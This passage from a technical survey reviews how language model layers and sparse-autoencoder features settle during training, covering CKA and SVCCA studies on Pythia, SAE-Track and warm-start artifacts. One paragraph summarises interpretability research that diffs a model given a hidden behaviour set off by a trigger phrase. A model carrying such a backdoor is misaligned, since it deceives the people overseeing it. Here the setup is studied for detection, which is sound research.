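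They used five sets of tags. Two covered part of speech, one with broad categories such as noun and verb and one with finer distinctions. Two covered a word's meaning or function in its sentence, and could distinguish a comma that joins a list from one that sets off an explanation. In the fifth, each word's tag was the Wikipedia article it came from, which served as a measure of topic.

Saphra and Lopez plotted the similarity scores as curves without listing the values, so the table gives only the order of the scores for the recurrent layers. The percentages measure how well each tagger performed on its own task.

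| Tags | Number of tags | Similarity to language model | Accuracy on next word's tag | Accuracy after training on shuffled tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, broad | 17 | Highest | 50% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | Lower | 51% | 14% |
| Semantic, broad | 14 | Lower | 55% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | Lower | 50% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | Lowest | 36% | 5% |

Saphra and Lopez estimated a realistic maximum for the similarity scores by comparing the language model with a second one that had the same design and data but different starting weights. The score rose during training to about 0.64, well below 1 even though both models were trained for the same task. For a minimum, they compared the language model with taggers trained on randomly shuffled tags. Those scores were above zero, probably because all the networks were trained on similar English text and learned some of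 its structure.

Saphra and Lopez had first tried a more common method, the diagnostic classifier, a small network that learns to predict a tag from the language model's hidden state. The classifier's results stayed roughly constant throughout training, even though the language model was improving and its representations were changing. They concluded that the method was not sensitive enough. The constant results could also mean that the information was already available after the first epoch, in which case the results were accurate and the later changes concerned something else.

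### Part of speech before topic

Similarity to the broad part-of-speech tagger was high from the start. Similarity to the topic tagger was the slowest to stabilise. It rose during training but stayed below similarity to the tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model at first discards the longer context it needs to identify a topic. One word often gives a good clue to the next word's part of speech, whereas identifying an article usually takes several words spread over a sentence or more.

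*Language Models Learn POS First* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), a short companion paper, shows the timing more clearly. The part-of-speech score peaked before the first cut in the learning rate, then fell slightly and levelled off, while the topic score continued to rise. Because Saphra and Lopez rescaled these scores to a maximum of 1, the curves are better evidence about timing than about how strongly the model represents each property.

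The same paper supports this order with a measurement that does not use SVCCA. When a language model makes an error on a word, training sends back a gradient, a vector that indicates how to change the weights. Saphra and Lopez measured how far each gradient was concentrated in a few entries:

$$c(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_1}$$

A gradient's concentration is measured as the vector's length divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This ratio is 0.1 for a vector with 100 equal entries and 1 for a vector with one non-zero entry. Gradients for common pronouns, prepositions and similar words became concentrated early and soon stabilised, while those for common nouns, verbs and other content words kept becoming more concentrated. This fits the same order, because words like "she" and "of" are strong clues to grammar, while content words reveal more about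 topic. The evidence is indirect, because a concentrated gradient shows only where the weights are changing.

The finding that part of speech comes before topic is the most secure comparison among the five sets of tags, because those two taggers used the same Wikipedia articles. These articles were also in the language model's training text, which may have raised both scores. The fine part-of-speech and semantic taggers were trained on a different collection, which could partly explain their lower scores. Saphra and Lopez checked this by running the comparison on text from that collection and found that the scores generally rose, but not enough to change their interpretation.

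The ranking changed when the taggers labeled the word just read instead of the next word. Similarity to the broad part-of-speech tagger fell sharply, and the fine part-of-speech tagger became the closest match. So the high score for broad categories applies to what the model predicts about the next word. The topic result is also uncertain, because the topic tagger was right only 36% of the time. A language model could represent topic well without resembling such an inaccurate tagger.

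### Shared features that fade

The embedding layers of the language model and all the taggers were very similar early in training but became less similar as training went on. In the first recurrent layer, the language model's similarity to every tagger fell at first and later rose. Saphra and Lopez conclude that lower layers begin by learning simple features that help with any prediction task, then lose them as the model specialises in predicting words.

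They connect this with the information bottleneck theory, in which a network first stores as much as it can about its input and then discards whatever the output does not need. Saphra later described the theory as disputed. Some researchers found the discarding stage only in networks with certain activation functions, and others disagreed about how to measure it. Comparing layers with taggers does not test the theory, because similarity to a tagger does not measure how much information a layer holds.

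Some of the similarity between embedding layers may also have a simpler cause, the repetition of common words. An embedding layer gives the same vector every time a word appears, and a few common words make up much of any English text. CCA can partly align two layers on those words even if the layers represent them quite differently. This could help explain why the scores were high, but it does not by itself explain why they fell.

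The fading of shared features is compatible with bottom-up convergence because the two findings compare a layer with different things. Bottom-up convergence concerns a layer's similarity to its own final state, which must reach 1 by the end of training. The fading concerns its similarity to a tagger, which has no fixed endpoint. Suppose an embedding layer scores 0.6 against its own final state and 0.5 against a tagger after the first epoch, and 0.9 and 0.4 after the tenth. It has moved closer to its final state and away from the tagger.

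They are not completely independent, though. The tagger had already finished training, so any change in the score must come from the language model. If an embedding layer's similarity to the tagger falls between epochs 10 and 20, the layer was still changing during those epochs. A fall confined to the first few epochs would be compatible with early convergence, while a long decline would show that the lowest layer settled slowly. A constant score does not prove that a layer has stopped changing, because the layer could change while staying equally similar to the tagger.

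The direct conflict with the 2017 result is therefore that the first recurrent layer settled slightly after the second. This order also weakens an argument Saphra and Lopez made at the outset. Earlier studies had found part of speech mainly in lower layers and more complex properties in higher ones, so Saphra and Lopez reasoned that if lower layers also settle first, a model should learn part of speech first. The model did learn part of speech before topic, but the lower recurrent layer did not settle first. The two properties also developed at different rates within the same layer, so we can't infer the order in which a model learns about language from the order in which its layers converge.

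## Transformers measured layer by layer

Experiments on recurrent language models left it unclear in what order layers converge. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared the layers of five Pythia transformers during training with their final state. Its results bear on whether layers settle early and whether they settle from the bottom up, either of which could be true without the other.

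### Linear CKA

Diehl Martinez and colleagues used linear CKA, the score that Kornblith and colleagues had proposed in place of CCA. The formula given earlier compares units, but an equivalent one compares inputs, which here are token positions. Let *X* and *Y* hold a layer's centred activations at one checkpoint and at the end of training, and multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. Each entry of *K* is the dot product of the layer's responses at two token positions, so it is large when the layer represents those positions alike. The score is the cosine between the two tables:

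$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

The numerator is large when positions that resemble each other at the checkpoint also resemble each other at the end of training. The denominator divides out the overall magnitude of each table, so uniform scaling doesn't change the ratio. Rotation doesn't change it either, because it leaves every dot product the same.

CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, so a single direction can dominate the score. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 30 and 100 directions with a variance of 1. If the first has reached its final form and the others are still unrelated to theirs, CKA is 30² / (30² + 100), or 0.9, even though the unsettled directions carry 77% of the variance. The unweighted average of the CCA correlations would be about 0.01. This matters particularly for transformers. In *Global Divergence,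 Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found that a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in transformers' residual streams, including Pythia's.

### Five sizes of Pythia

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add a vector to the residual stream. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared these vectors instead of the stream itself. This avoids the problem that skip connections caused in the 2017 residual network, though the vectors still depend on the layers below.

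The team ran the last batch of training text through models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They tested each model before training, at the ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps up to 143,000. After step 3,000, the checkpoints are 7% of training apart, so the timing is approximate.

By 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for MLP outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. The larger models also approached their final state more steadily. Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models "stabilise" within the first fifth of training, while most layers of the smaller ones keep changing for much longer.

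"Stabilise" is a strong word for an average of 0.7, since every layer must reach 1 by the end of training. The paper sets no threshold for stabilising. Its later analysis counts a layer as converging early if its CKA reaches 0.45 by 10% of training, which shows only that the layer has started to resemble its final state.

The raw scores also lack a baseline, because Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the untrained checkpoint but did not correct the later scores for it. Architecture alone can produce high scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, though it compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model.

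They report that earlier layers approached their final state faster at every model size. They describe no reversal between attention and MLP layers, although MLP outputs had converged further on average in the largest model. Average convergence was higher in the larger models because more of their upper layers converged early. Greater size therefore seems to shorten the delay between lower and upper layers without removing it. The evidence for the order is a set of curves, with no numbers for the length of the delay.

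Something other than size may explain why the larger models converged faster. The smallest model's peak learning rate was about six times the largest model's, and bigger steps could keep its layers changing for longer. Width also differs, from 512 units to 2,560, and wider layers can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to training. Fehlauer and colleagues offer some independent support for an effect of size, since they found that the outputs of larger models converge faster across random seeds. Their measure compares predictions, so layer width cannot inflate it, but the difference in learning rates remains a possible explanation.

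### Effective rank and late convergence

Diehl Martinez and colleagues investigated why small language models sometimes get worse late in pretraining. They suspected that the layers that settle late use only some of their available dimensions. To test this, they examined the weight matrices through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream.

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The ordinary rank counts how many are above zero, however small they are. Effective rank takes their relative sizes into account:

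$$\mathrm{ER}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the singular values, which is highest when they are all equal. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

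To compare models of different widths, the team reports dividing effective rank by the width of the space that the matrix reads from. With that divisor, the ratio could never exceed a quarter for Pythia's MLPs, whose inner layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. But the paper uses a cut-off of 0.95 for these layers, so the team probably divided by the largest possible rank instead.

Larger models used a slightly larger share of their dimensions, and that share stabilised early. In smaller models the share kept falling, especially in the later layers. The gradients, which determine how the weights change, differed in a similar way.

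The team then classified each layer by whether it converged early, and separately by whether its effective rank was high or low at the end of training. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the two classifications, which is 1 when they agree on every layer and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Correlation, attention | Correlation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
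| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The link between a layer's rank and its convergence is strong for attention and mostly weak for MLPs. Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest that MLP ranks vary little because they are high nearly everywhere outside the smallest model. The perfect correlation for the 70M model rests on only six layers. Depth could also explain much of the pattern, because later layers in small models both converge late and lose rank. The team calls the finding purely correlational and proposes raising a layer's rank to see whether it then converges faster.

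A matrix can keep changing while its effective rank stays steady, because effective rank ignores which directions the matrix uses. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, had already examined those directions in Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each of the 30 strongest directions in a weight matrix, it listed the 20 most closely associated tokens and counted exact matches with the lists from the end of training. Matches became common only near the end of training, though larger models were steadier. Exact matching is a strict test, since a list fails if one token changes, but some directions with a recognisable meaning also drifted slowly to another meaning.

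### Later tests of early settling

A different method gave a result less favourable to early convergence in small models. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built a dictionary for each layer from the model's own activations. Their procedure goes through a fixed text and approximates each activation vector using those already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, it adds the new vector, labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. The similarity score for two dictionaries is the number of labels they share divided by the number that appear in either, so no directions need to be aligned.

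Leask and colleagues applied this every 10,000 steps to the 70M, 160M and 410M Pythia models, leaving out the last layer. The first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with their final state, but only in the last third of training. No other layer reached 1 before the end, and at the second-to-last checkpoint, deeper layers were less similar to their final state. This supports bottom-up convergence and is evidence against early convergence, at least in small models. It is consistent with the 2024 study, which also found that small models settle slowly.

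The dictionary score may exaggerate late changes, because a small shift in one activation can push its error over the threshold, and adding that activation to the dictionary can affect which later ones the procedure adds. But the score did reach 1 for the first two layers, so it can detect a stable layer. It also identified matching layers in separately trained copies of GPT-2 small 88% of the time, compared with 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA.

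Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found much earlier convergence when they compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. To stop the strongest directions from dominating CKA, they rescaled each model's activations so that every direction had the same variance. They also took 10,000 tokens and measured how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, both scores between Pythia and the fully trained Mamba were already high and matched Pythia's similarity to its own final state.

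That last comparison limits what we can conclude from the result about settling. A layer that had nearly finished changing should resemble its own final state more than it resembles a different architecture. If the two similarities are equal at step 5,000, the layer may have learned mostly the structure that any good language model learns from the text, and may still have to learn the details specific to this run. Kapoor and colleagues found that similarity between pairs of Pythia-160M models peaked at around the same step, which fits this reading.

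Other properties took longer to settle. The share of variance in the strongest direction and the evenness of variance across directions stabilised about 25% of the way through training. The effective rank of the activations rose and then fell. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also found that this rank changes direction during pretraining, with three phases in OLMo-2 and in Pythia models of a billion parameters or more. The pattern was the same at different depths. When a large transformer settles therefore depends on the property measured, so 4% and 25% of training can both be right for the same model.

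### Later tests of the order

The pattern of lower layers settling first has held up better on Pythia, and the architecture may partly explain why its lowest layer does so. Conjecture found that the token embeddings take on their main structure quickly and then change little. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives the embeddings before attention has added anything from other tokens, and its input is therefore stable from early in training. When researchers track individual features, the top layer of Pythia-160M changes late.

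But upper layers can start developing before the lower ones have finished. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer transformer with 270 million parameters and measured how narrowly its attention focused. By 3% of training, attention in the upper half of the layers was already concentrated on a few earlier tokens. At the same checkpoint, the lower layers were only beginning to find earlier occurrences of the current token, a skill that higher layers can build on. The model already depended on its upper-layer attention. Disabling the weights that determine where the upper half attends raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 82 points.

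Zhu and colleagues then cut the learning rate for those weights to a quarter during early training. Upper attention became sharp at 20% of training instead of 3%, while the lower layers developed on the same schedule as before. Average final perplexity over three runs improved from 26.8 to 26.3, and the model needed 13% fewer tokens to match the ordinary run. Upper layers can evidently become fixed too early, fitting patterns in input that is still changing.

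This does not show that upper layers converge before lower ones, because sharp attention can still move to different tokens, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare the layers with their final state. Their test of maturity in the lower layers was also lenient, requiring only 0.5% of attention, on average, to go to the previous occurrence of a token. The effect also depends on the MLP's design. Slowing the upper attention helped much less in models with gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together and are common in newer language models. Pythia's MLPs are not gated, so its upper attention could sharpen early too, but these studies did not test that.

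### Layer changes during reinforcement learning

Lower layers also change least in a recent study of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 training steps on mathematics problems. For each layer studied, they trained one sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the starting model and all later checkpoints, then froze it, so each feature has the same decoder direction at every checkpoint.

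Du and colleagues define a feature's drift as the change in its average activation over the run:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i(T) - \bar f_i(0)$$

where the bar denotes an average over prompts, 0 is the start of reinforcement learning and *T* is the end. This is a different quantity from directional drift, which is zero here by design. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. The paper also gives drifts of up to 0.81 for single features in other comparisons, so the trend with depth is more informative than the absolute values.

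These figures describe a model that had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned. Its lower layers barely changed during a short period of further training, but the figures don't indicate when those layers had settled. Layer 6 could have been the last to settle in pretraining and still have shown a drift of 0.013 here. Du and colleagues also measure how far a layer has moved from an already well-trained state, whereas pretraining studies measure how close it is to its final state.

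The task also required little change in the model's lower layers. The reward required a correct answer in a particular format, and the features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around equations. Such changes can happen in layers near the output.

Some of the increase with depth may come from accumulation, because the residual stream at layer 27 contains the changes made by every layer below it. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA to compare the language model ALBERT before and after training on a specific task, and found that the representations in later layers had changed far more than those in earlier ones. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so training changed every layer's weights equally, and the effect on the activations grew each time the model applied them.

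## Tracking features with a chain of sparse autoencoders

A frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the one Du and colleagues used, cannot show whether decoder directions move. Tracking that movement requires a dictionary that changes with the model and a way to match features from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues proposed a method for this, SAE-Track, in December 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. They reported that a feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning has stabilized.

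### How the chain works

SAE-Track trains its first SAE from random weights on the activations of the untrained language model. It then copies the trained weights into a second SAE, which continues training on activations from the next checkpoint, and repeats this to the end of the run. Stecher and colleagues call this copying "warm-start weight inheritance". Feature 20,242 at each later checkpoint therefore starts from the weights of feature 20,242 at the previous one, so the index is used to identify the feature across checkpoints.

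Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE for Pythia-410M on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. They used every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about one every 5,000 steps after that. In total, they trained nearly 60 SAEs on about 1.1 billion tokens. Training each SAE from scratch on 300 million tokens would have taken about 17 billion tokens.

The method relies on the model's activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove a limited version of this. Suppose that training takes plain gradient steps with learning rate η, that the gradient is never longer than *G*, and that a change in the weights changes the activations by at most *L* times as much. Then one step can move an activation vector **x** only this far:

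$$\|\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1}\| \le \eta L G$$

Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the bound allows a thousand times as much movement between them as in a single step, and five thousand times as much across the later gaps. Xu and colleagues accept that real training may not meet the theorem's assumptions, and they use the theorem as motivation. The dictionary could change even if the activations barely did, because SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different features.

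The main results come from the residual stream just before layer 4 of Pythia-410M, about a sixth of the way up the model. Xu and colleagues report largely consistent results for Pythia-160M (before layer 4), Pythia-1.4B (before layer 3), and the small (before layer 5) and medium (before layer 6) versions of Stanford's GPT-2 replication. All five positions are in the lower half of their models.

### Token-level and concept-level features

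Xu and colleagues sort features into two kinds by the inputs that activate them. A token-level feature fires mainly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature fires on a set of tokens with related meanings. Their example is a feature for user authentication, which fires on the word "authentication" and on the code fragment "getRole()".

Token-level features exist before training. An untrained transformer gives similar activations to two occurrences of the same token in similar contexts, because similar inputs pass through the same random weights. Those weights don't give related but different text, such as "authentication" and "getRole()", similar activations, so concept-level features have to be learned.

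Xu and colleagues therefore divide training into three phases. During initialization and warm-up, only token-level features are meaningful, and the rest are noise. In the emergent phase, concept-level features appear and the noise gradually disappears. In the convergent phase, both token-level and concept-level features settle into stable, interpretable states. The boundaries between phases are approximate. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, the inputs for concept-level features start out scattered, draw together over checkpoints from step 16 to step 5,000, and form stable clusters by step 50,000, about a third of the way through training.

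Individual features follow three patterns. A maintained feature keeps firing on the same token. A shifting feature starts with one token and moves to another token or to a concept. A grouping feature starts out noisy and becomes meaningful. The table summarises examples from Pythia-410M and includes a feature for the word "firm" that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three.

| Pattern | Untrained model | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | End of training |
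|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Shifting to a token | "ignorance" | "Function" in code, French "graisse" | "Function" in code |
| Shifting to a concept | Words beginning "Catal-" | "Catalan", names with "Louis" | Spanish names such as "Luis" |
| Grouping | "infrastructure", "Kim" | "compelling", "uneasy" | "compelling", "credible" |
| Narrowing | "firm", both senses | "firm", both senses | "firm", companies only |

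Before training, the last of these features fired on both "hold firm" and "the US firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples still included both a firm mattress and a brokerage firm. By the end of training, they were all companies, mostly law firms. Xu and colleagues describe this as a token-level feature degrading to the word's most prominent meaning.

The feature always fired on the same token, so anyone labelling it by that token would call it stable from the start, but its firing pattern changed. As a hypothetical example, suppose "firm" occurs 100 times in 20,000 token positions and means a company in 60 of them. If the feature at first fires equally on all 100 and later only on the 60, its early firing pattern has a correlation of 0.77 with its final one.

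### The progress measure

Xu and colleagues also wanted to know whether features form suddenly or gradually. For each feature, they took the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly at the end of training. They then went back through the checkpoints and measured how similar the model's activations for those inputs were to one another, compared with activations for randomly chosen inputs:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(\mathcal{A}_i^t\big) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}}^t\big)$$

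$$\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos(\mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{x}_k)$$

Here 𝒜ᵢᵗ is the set of activation vectors at checkpoint *t* for the inputs belonging to feature *i*, and *n* is the number of vectors in a set. For example, 25 inputs give 300 pairs. If the cosine similarities of those pairs average 0.7 and those of random pairs average 0.2, the measure is 0.5. A second version of the measure replaces each activation vector with the full list of feature activations that the SAE at that checkpoint computes from it.

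Token-level features score high from the beginning and stay high, while concept-level features start lower and rise gradually. Xu and colleagues found the same trend when they measured similarity by the overlap between sets of active features instead of by cosine.

The chain has the least effect on the scores based on the model's own activations. These use only the last SAE, to choose the 25 inputs, so the weights that earlier SAEs inherited cannot directly change the earlier scores. But choosing inputs with the last SAE favours scores from the end of training. If a feature represented a coherent concept at step 5,000 and later came to include different words, its score at step 5,000 would be low because the inputs didn't match the feature at that stage. A gradual rise in the score could therefore come from a change in which words the feature includes, as well as from the feature forming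 slowly.

Repeated tokens can also raise the score. Xu and colleagues describe a weak concept-level feature that responds to suffixes, with ten of its inputs ending in "-ing" and fifteen in "-ed". Of the 300 pairs of inputs, 150 share a suffix, so half of the pairs in the average can score high before the model has learned to treat the two suffixes alike. Xu and colleagues conclude that token-level and concept-level features form a spectrum, and leave a precise scale for later work.

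In the small GPT-2 model, the measure dropped to nearly zero early in training because activations for unrelated inputs had come to point in almost the same direction. The measure cannot exceed 1 minus the cosine similarity of random pairs. If that similarity is 0.99, even identical activations score only 0.01. Xu and colleagues call this "feature collapse" and warn that it also disrupts tracking. They found a severe case in only one of the models they tested.

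A feature can score high while its direction is still changing. The score depends on the angles within a group of activations, and these stay the same if the whole group rotates.

### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues computed the cosine between each feature's decoder direction at a checkpoint and its direction at the end of training. They plotted the distribution of these cosines across all features at selected checkpoints, and individual curves for a sample of features. Most directions started far from their final values and approached them gradually. A typical curve stayed roughly level at first, rose suddenly, and then flattened towards the end.

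They then drew the path of each sampled decoder direction through training and coloured the part after the feature had "formed". The directions kept moving after that point. The paper's central result is that the inputs a feature responds to can become stable while its direction is still changing.

The result depends heavily on what counts as "formed". A feature is formed once a reader judges that it has reached the meaning it will keep, and Xu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for how stable that meaning has to be. Maintained features count as formed at every checkpoint, including the one before training, while shifting and grouping features count as formed only later.

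Maintained features are almost guaranteed to drift somewhat after formation. The direction that represents "information" in an untrained model reflects random weights, which training then changes. Because the feature counts as formed from step 0, all of the direction's movement counts as drift after formation. Shifting and grouping features provide a better test, but the paper gives no separate figures for them.

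Some of the remaining drift could come from changes in meaning that a feature's label misses. When the "firm" feature stops firing on mattresses, it has to reconstruct different activations, so its best direction probably changes too. Someone who had labelled it "the word *firm*" would record a change in direction but no change in meaning. Checking this would require comparing full firing patterns, including weak activations, at the same checkpoints as the directions.

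The size of the effect is also unclear, because the evidence consists mostly of plots. Xu and colleagues do not report how far the average feature turned after it formed, so the movement could be 10 degrees or 60. They illustrate the three patterns with a few examples from a dictionary of more than 61,000 features, and leave out features that rarely or never fired.

### What warm starts can create

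A decoder direction can move between checkpoints because the language model has changed or because the SAE has been trained further. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous data release, describes how to separate these effects by retraining the SAE with the same recipe on an unchanged model and measuring how far the directions move. The release comes from a study of 112 SAEs across five fine-tuning runs and four layers, and it states that "retraining alone moves the basis". This does not establish how much retraining moves decoder directions during pretraining, and SAE-Track does not include this control.

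Small movements could add up over a long chain. Suppose the language model never changed, but each of 57 retrainings turned a feature's direction by about 8 degrees at random (a cosine of 0.99 with the previous direction). The first direction would have a cosine of about 0.56 with the last, and the halfway direction would have a cosine of about 0.75 with the last. A plot of similarity to the final direction would climb smoothly to 1, as if the model were converging.

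Xu and colleagues found curves with a level stretch, a sudden rise and a plateau, whereas random turns of constant size would give a steady climb. The sudden rise is hard to explain by retraining alone and fits their emergent phase. The slow movement near the end could more easily come from retraining, and much of the drift in shifting and grouping features after they form may fall in that part of the curve.

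A warm start can also make the SAE's decoder direction lag behind the model, because each later SAE receives at most a twentieth of the first one's training. Suppose the model's own direction for a feature turned by 90 degrees between two checkpoints and then stopped. If each retraining closed 30% of the remaining angle, the decoder direction would still be about 15 degrees away after five retrainings, and the abrupt change in the model would look like gradual drift.

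Xu and colleagues checked that the last SAE in the chain resembled one trained in the usual way on the final checkpoint. The two had similar loss, reconstruction quality and numbers of active features. But an SAE can do well on such measures while its directions stay near their starting point. Working with the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's loss levels off early while its decoder directions remain close to their initial values. They then trained SAEs in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. After 500 million tokens, these explained only 6% less of the variance than unconstrained SAEs and scored as well on an automated test of interpretability.

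This affects how to interpret the order that Xu and colleagues report. In the constrained SAEs, the encoder could learn which inputs should activate a feature, while the decoder could barely change. If the encoder in a warm-started chain adapts faster than the decoder, a feature's meaning will appear to settle before its direction, regardless of what happens inside the language model. Korznikov and colleagues did not study chains, and their SAEs started from random directions instead of trained ones, so the size of any lag in SAE-Track is unknown.

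Shared starting weights can also make features look more persistent than they are. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined a type of SAE that other researchers had reported as unusually stable across training runs. Its directions are weighted averages of a fixed set of reference points. The earlier tests had started every run from the same directions. On activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the distance between the dictionaries of two runs started this way was zero at the start and remained zero. When the runs started from different random directions, the distance was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary SAE.

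Brzozowski and Chung distinguish "stability", meaning agreement at the end, from "stabilization", meaning that runs with different starting points move together. In SAE-Track, neighbouring checkpoints agree partly because their dictionaries share a starting point. Each new SAE trains on at most 15 million tokens, so it has little time to move away from its predecessor, even if a different dictionary would fit the new activations better.

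### What warm starts can hide

A dictionary entry can keep its index while the feature it represents changes. The first dictionary describes an untrained model, so its only meaningful entries are token-level features. The last must describe a trained model that represents many concepts. Since the number of entries is fixed, some of them have to change to represent new features.

The entry that moved from "ignorance" to "Function" may be a case of this. The language model could have represented "ignorance" throughout, with another dictionary entry taking it over. It could also have represented "Function" earlier under a different index. Following one index would then make it look as if a feature had changed its meaning, when two separate features had each continued. Checking this would require searching the whole dictionary at each checkpoint for the closest match to each feature.

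Xu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They give several reasons why an index cannot be followed strictly through training: features merge during the emergent phase, some checkpoints are far apart, SAEs select from a large pool of possible features, and the early token-level features have to be replaced by others. They respond that SAE-Track is "a study tool rather than an engineering evaluation framework", meant for learning how features change and not for enforcing a strict match. That defence is reasonable for the three patterns as descriptions, but it works less well for directional drift, because that measurement compares the same index at two checkpoints and assumes that both belong to one feature.

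*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, used a similar method with more controls. They started with a dictionary for an ordinary language model, then continued training the dictionary on a version of the model with a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. They introduced the new model and the new training text in both orders, and looked for features whose directions rotated sharply each time. They also ran a baseline with the same text and a model that had never learned the behaviour. Some features that fired on the new text rotated in this baseline too, though generally less. The team also warned that a whole representation might "drift" during fine-tuning, rotating without any important change in how the model works.

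### Tracking backwards

A chain could also run in reverse, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint and passing its weights back through successively earlier checkpoints. Each index would then start with a feature of the trained model instead of a token or noise from the untrained model.

Running the chain in reverse would be a useful check on lag. In the forward chain, a slow decoder keeps old directions, which makes convergence look later than it was. In a backward chain, it would keep the final directions, which would make convergence look earlier. If drift appeared in both chains, neither decoder lag alone nor starting with a dictionary for random weights alone could explain it.

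Retraining an SAE moves its feature directions whether the chain runs forward or backward, so a backward chain would still need a control in which the model stays unchanged. Nor would it ensure that an index keeps tracking the same concept. A concept that the model learns at step 5,000 has no counterpart at step 0, so the SAE would have to use that index for something else by the time the chain got there. Chains in both directions also rely on inherited weights to connect one checkpoint with the next. Stecher and colleagues avoided this by training a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and matching features by their firing patterns.

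### No comparison between layers

SAE-Track could test whether features in lower layers settle before those in higher ones, but the main results of Xu and colleagues come from one layer in each model, so they don't show which layers settle first. Comparing layers would require measuring, for example, the training step at which the typical feature in each layer reaches a given cosine similarity with its final direction. Even then, differences in how well each layer's SAE tracks the model during training could make one layer appear to settle before another.

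The main results come from layer 4 of a 24-layer model, which should be among the earlier layers to settle if lower layers settle first. But Xu and colleagues found directions there that kept moving long after the first few thousand steps. Part of that drift could be a rotation shared by all the directions, which would not change the CKA scores of Diehl Martinez and colleagues. Cosines measured one feature at a time cannot distinguish such a rotation from features moving relative to one another.

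## Tracking features with separately trained dictionaries

A dictionary trained from scratch at each checkpoint avoids both the lag and the false persistence that a chain can create. Du and colleagues ruled out separate dictionaries because feature numbers do not correspond from one dictionary to the next, but Stecher and colleagues matched features by their firing patterns.

They used seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M: the untrained model and steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained SAEs on the residual stream at four depths: layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 in the smaller model and layers 4, 11, 17 and 23 in the larger one. Layers are numbered from zero, so 11 and 23 are the top layers.

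Stecher and colleagues treated two features at successive checkpoints as the same feature if their firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. This test is fairly loose. If two features each fire equally strongly on 100 of 20,000 positions, they pass if they share 51 of those positions. After several such matches, a feature could fire mostly on different tokens from those it started with.

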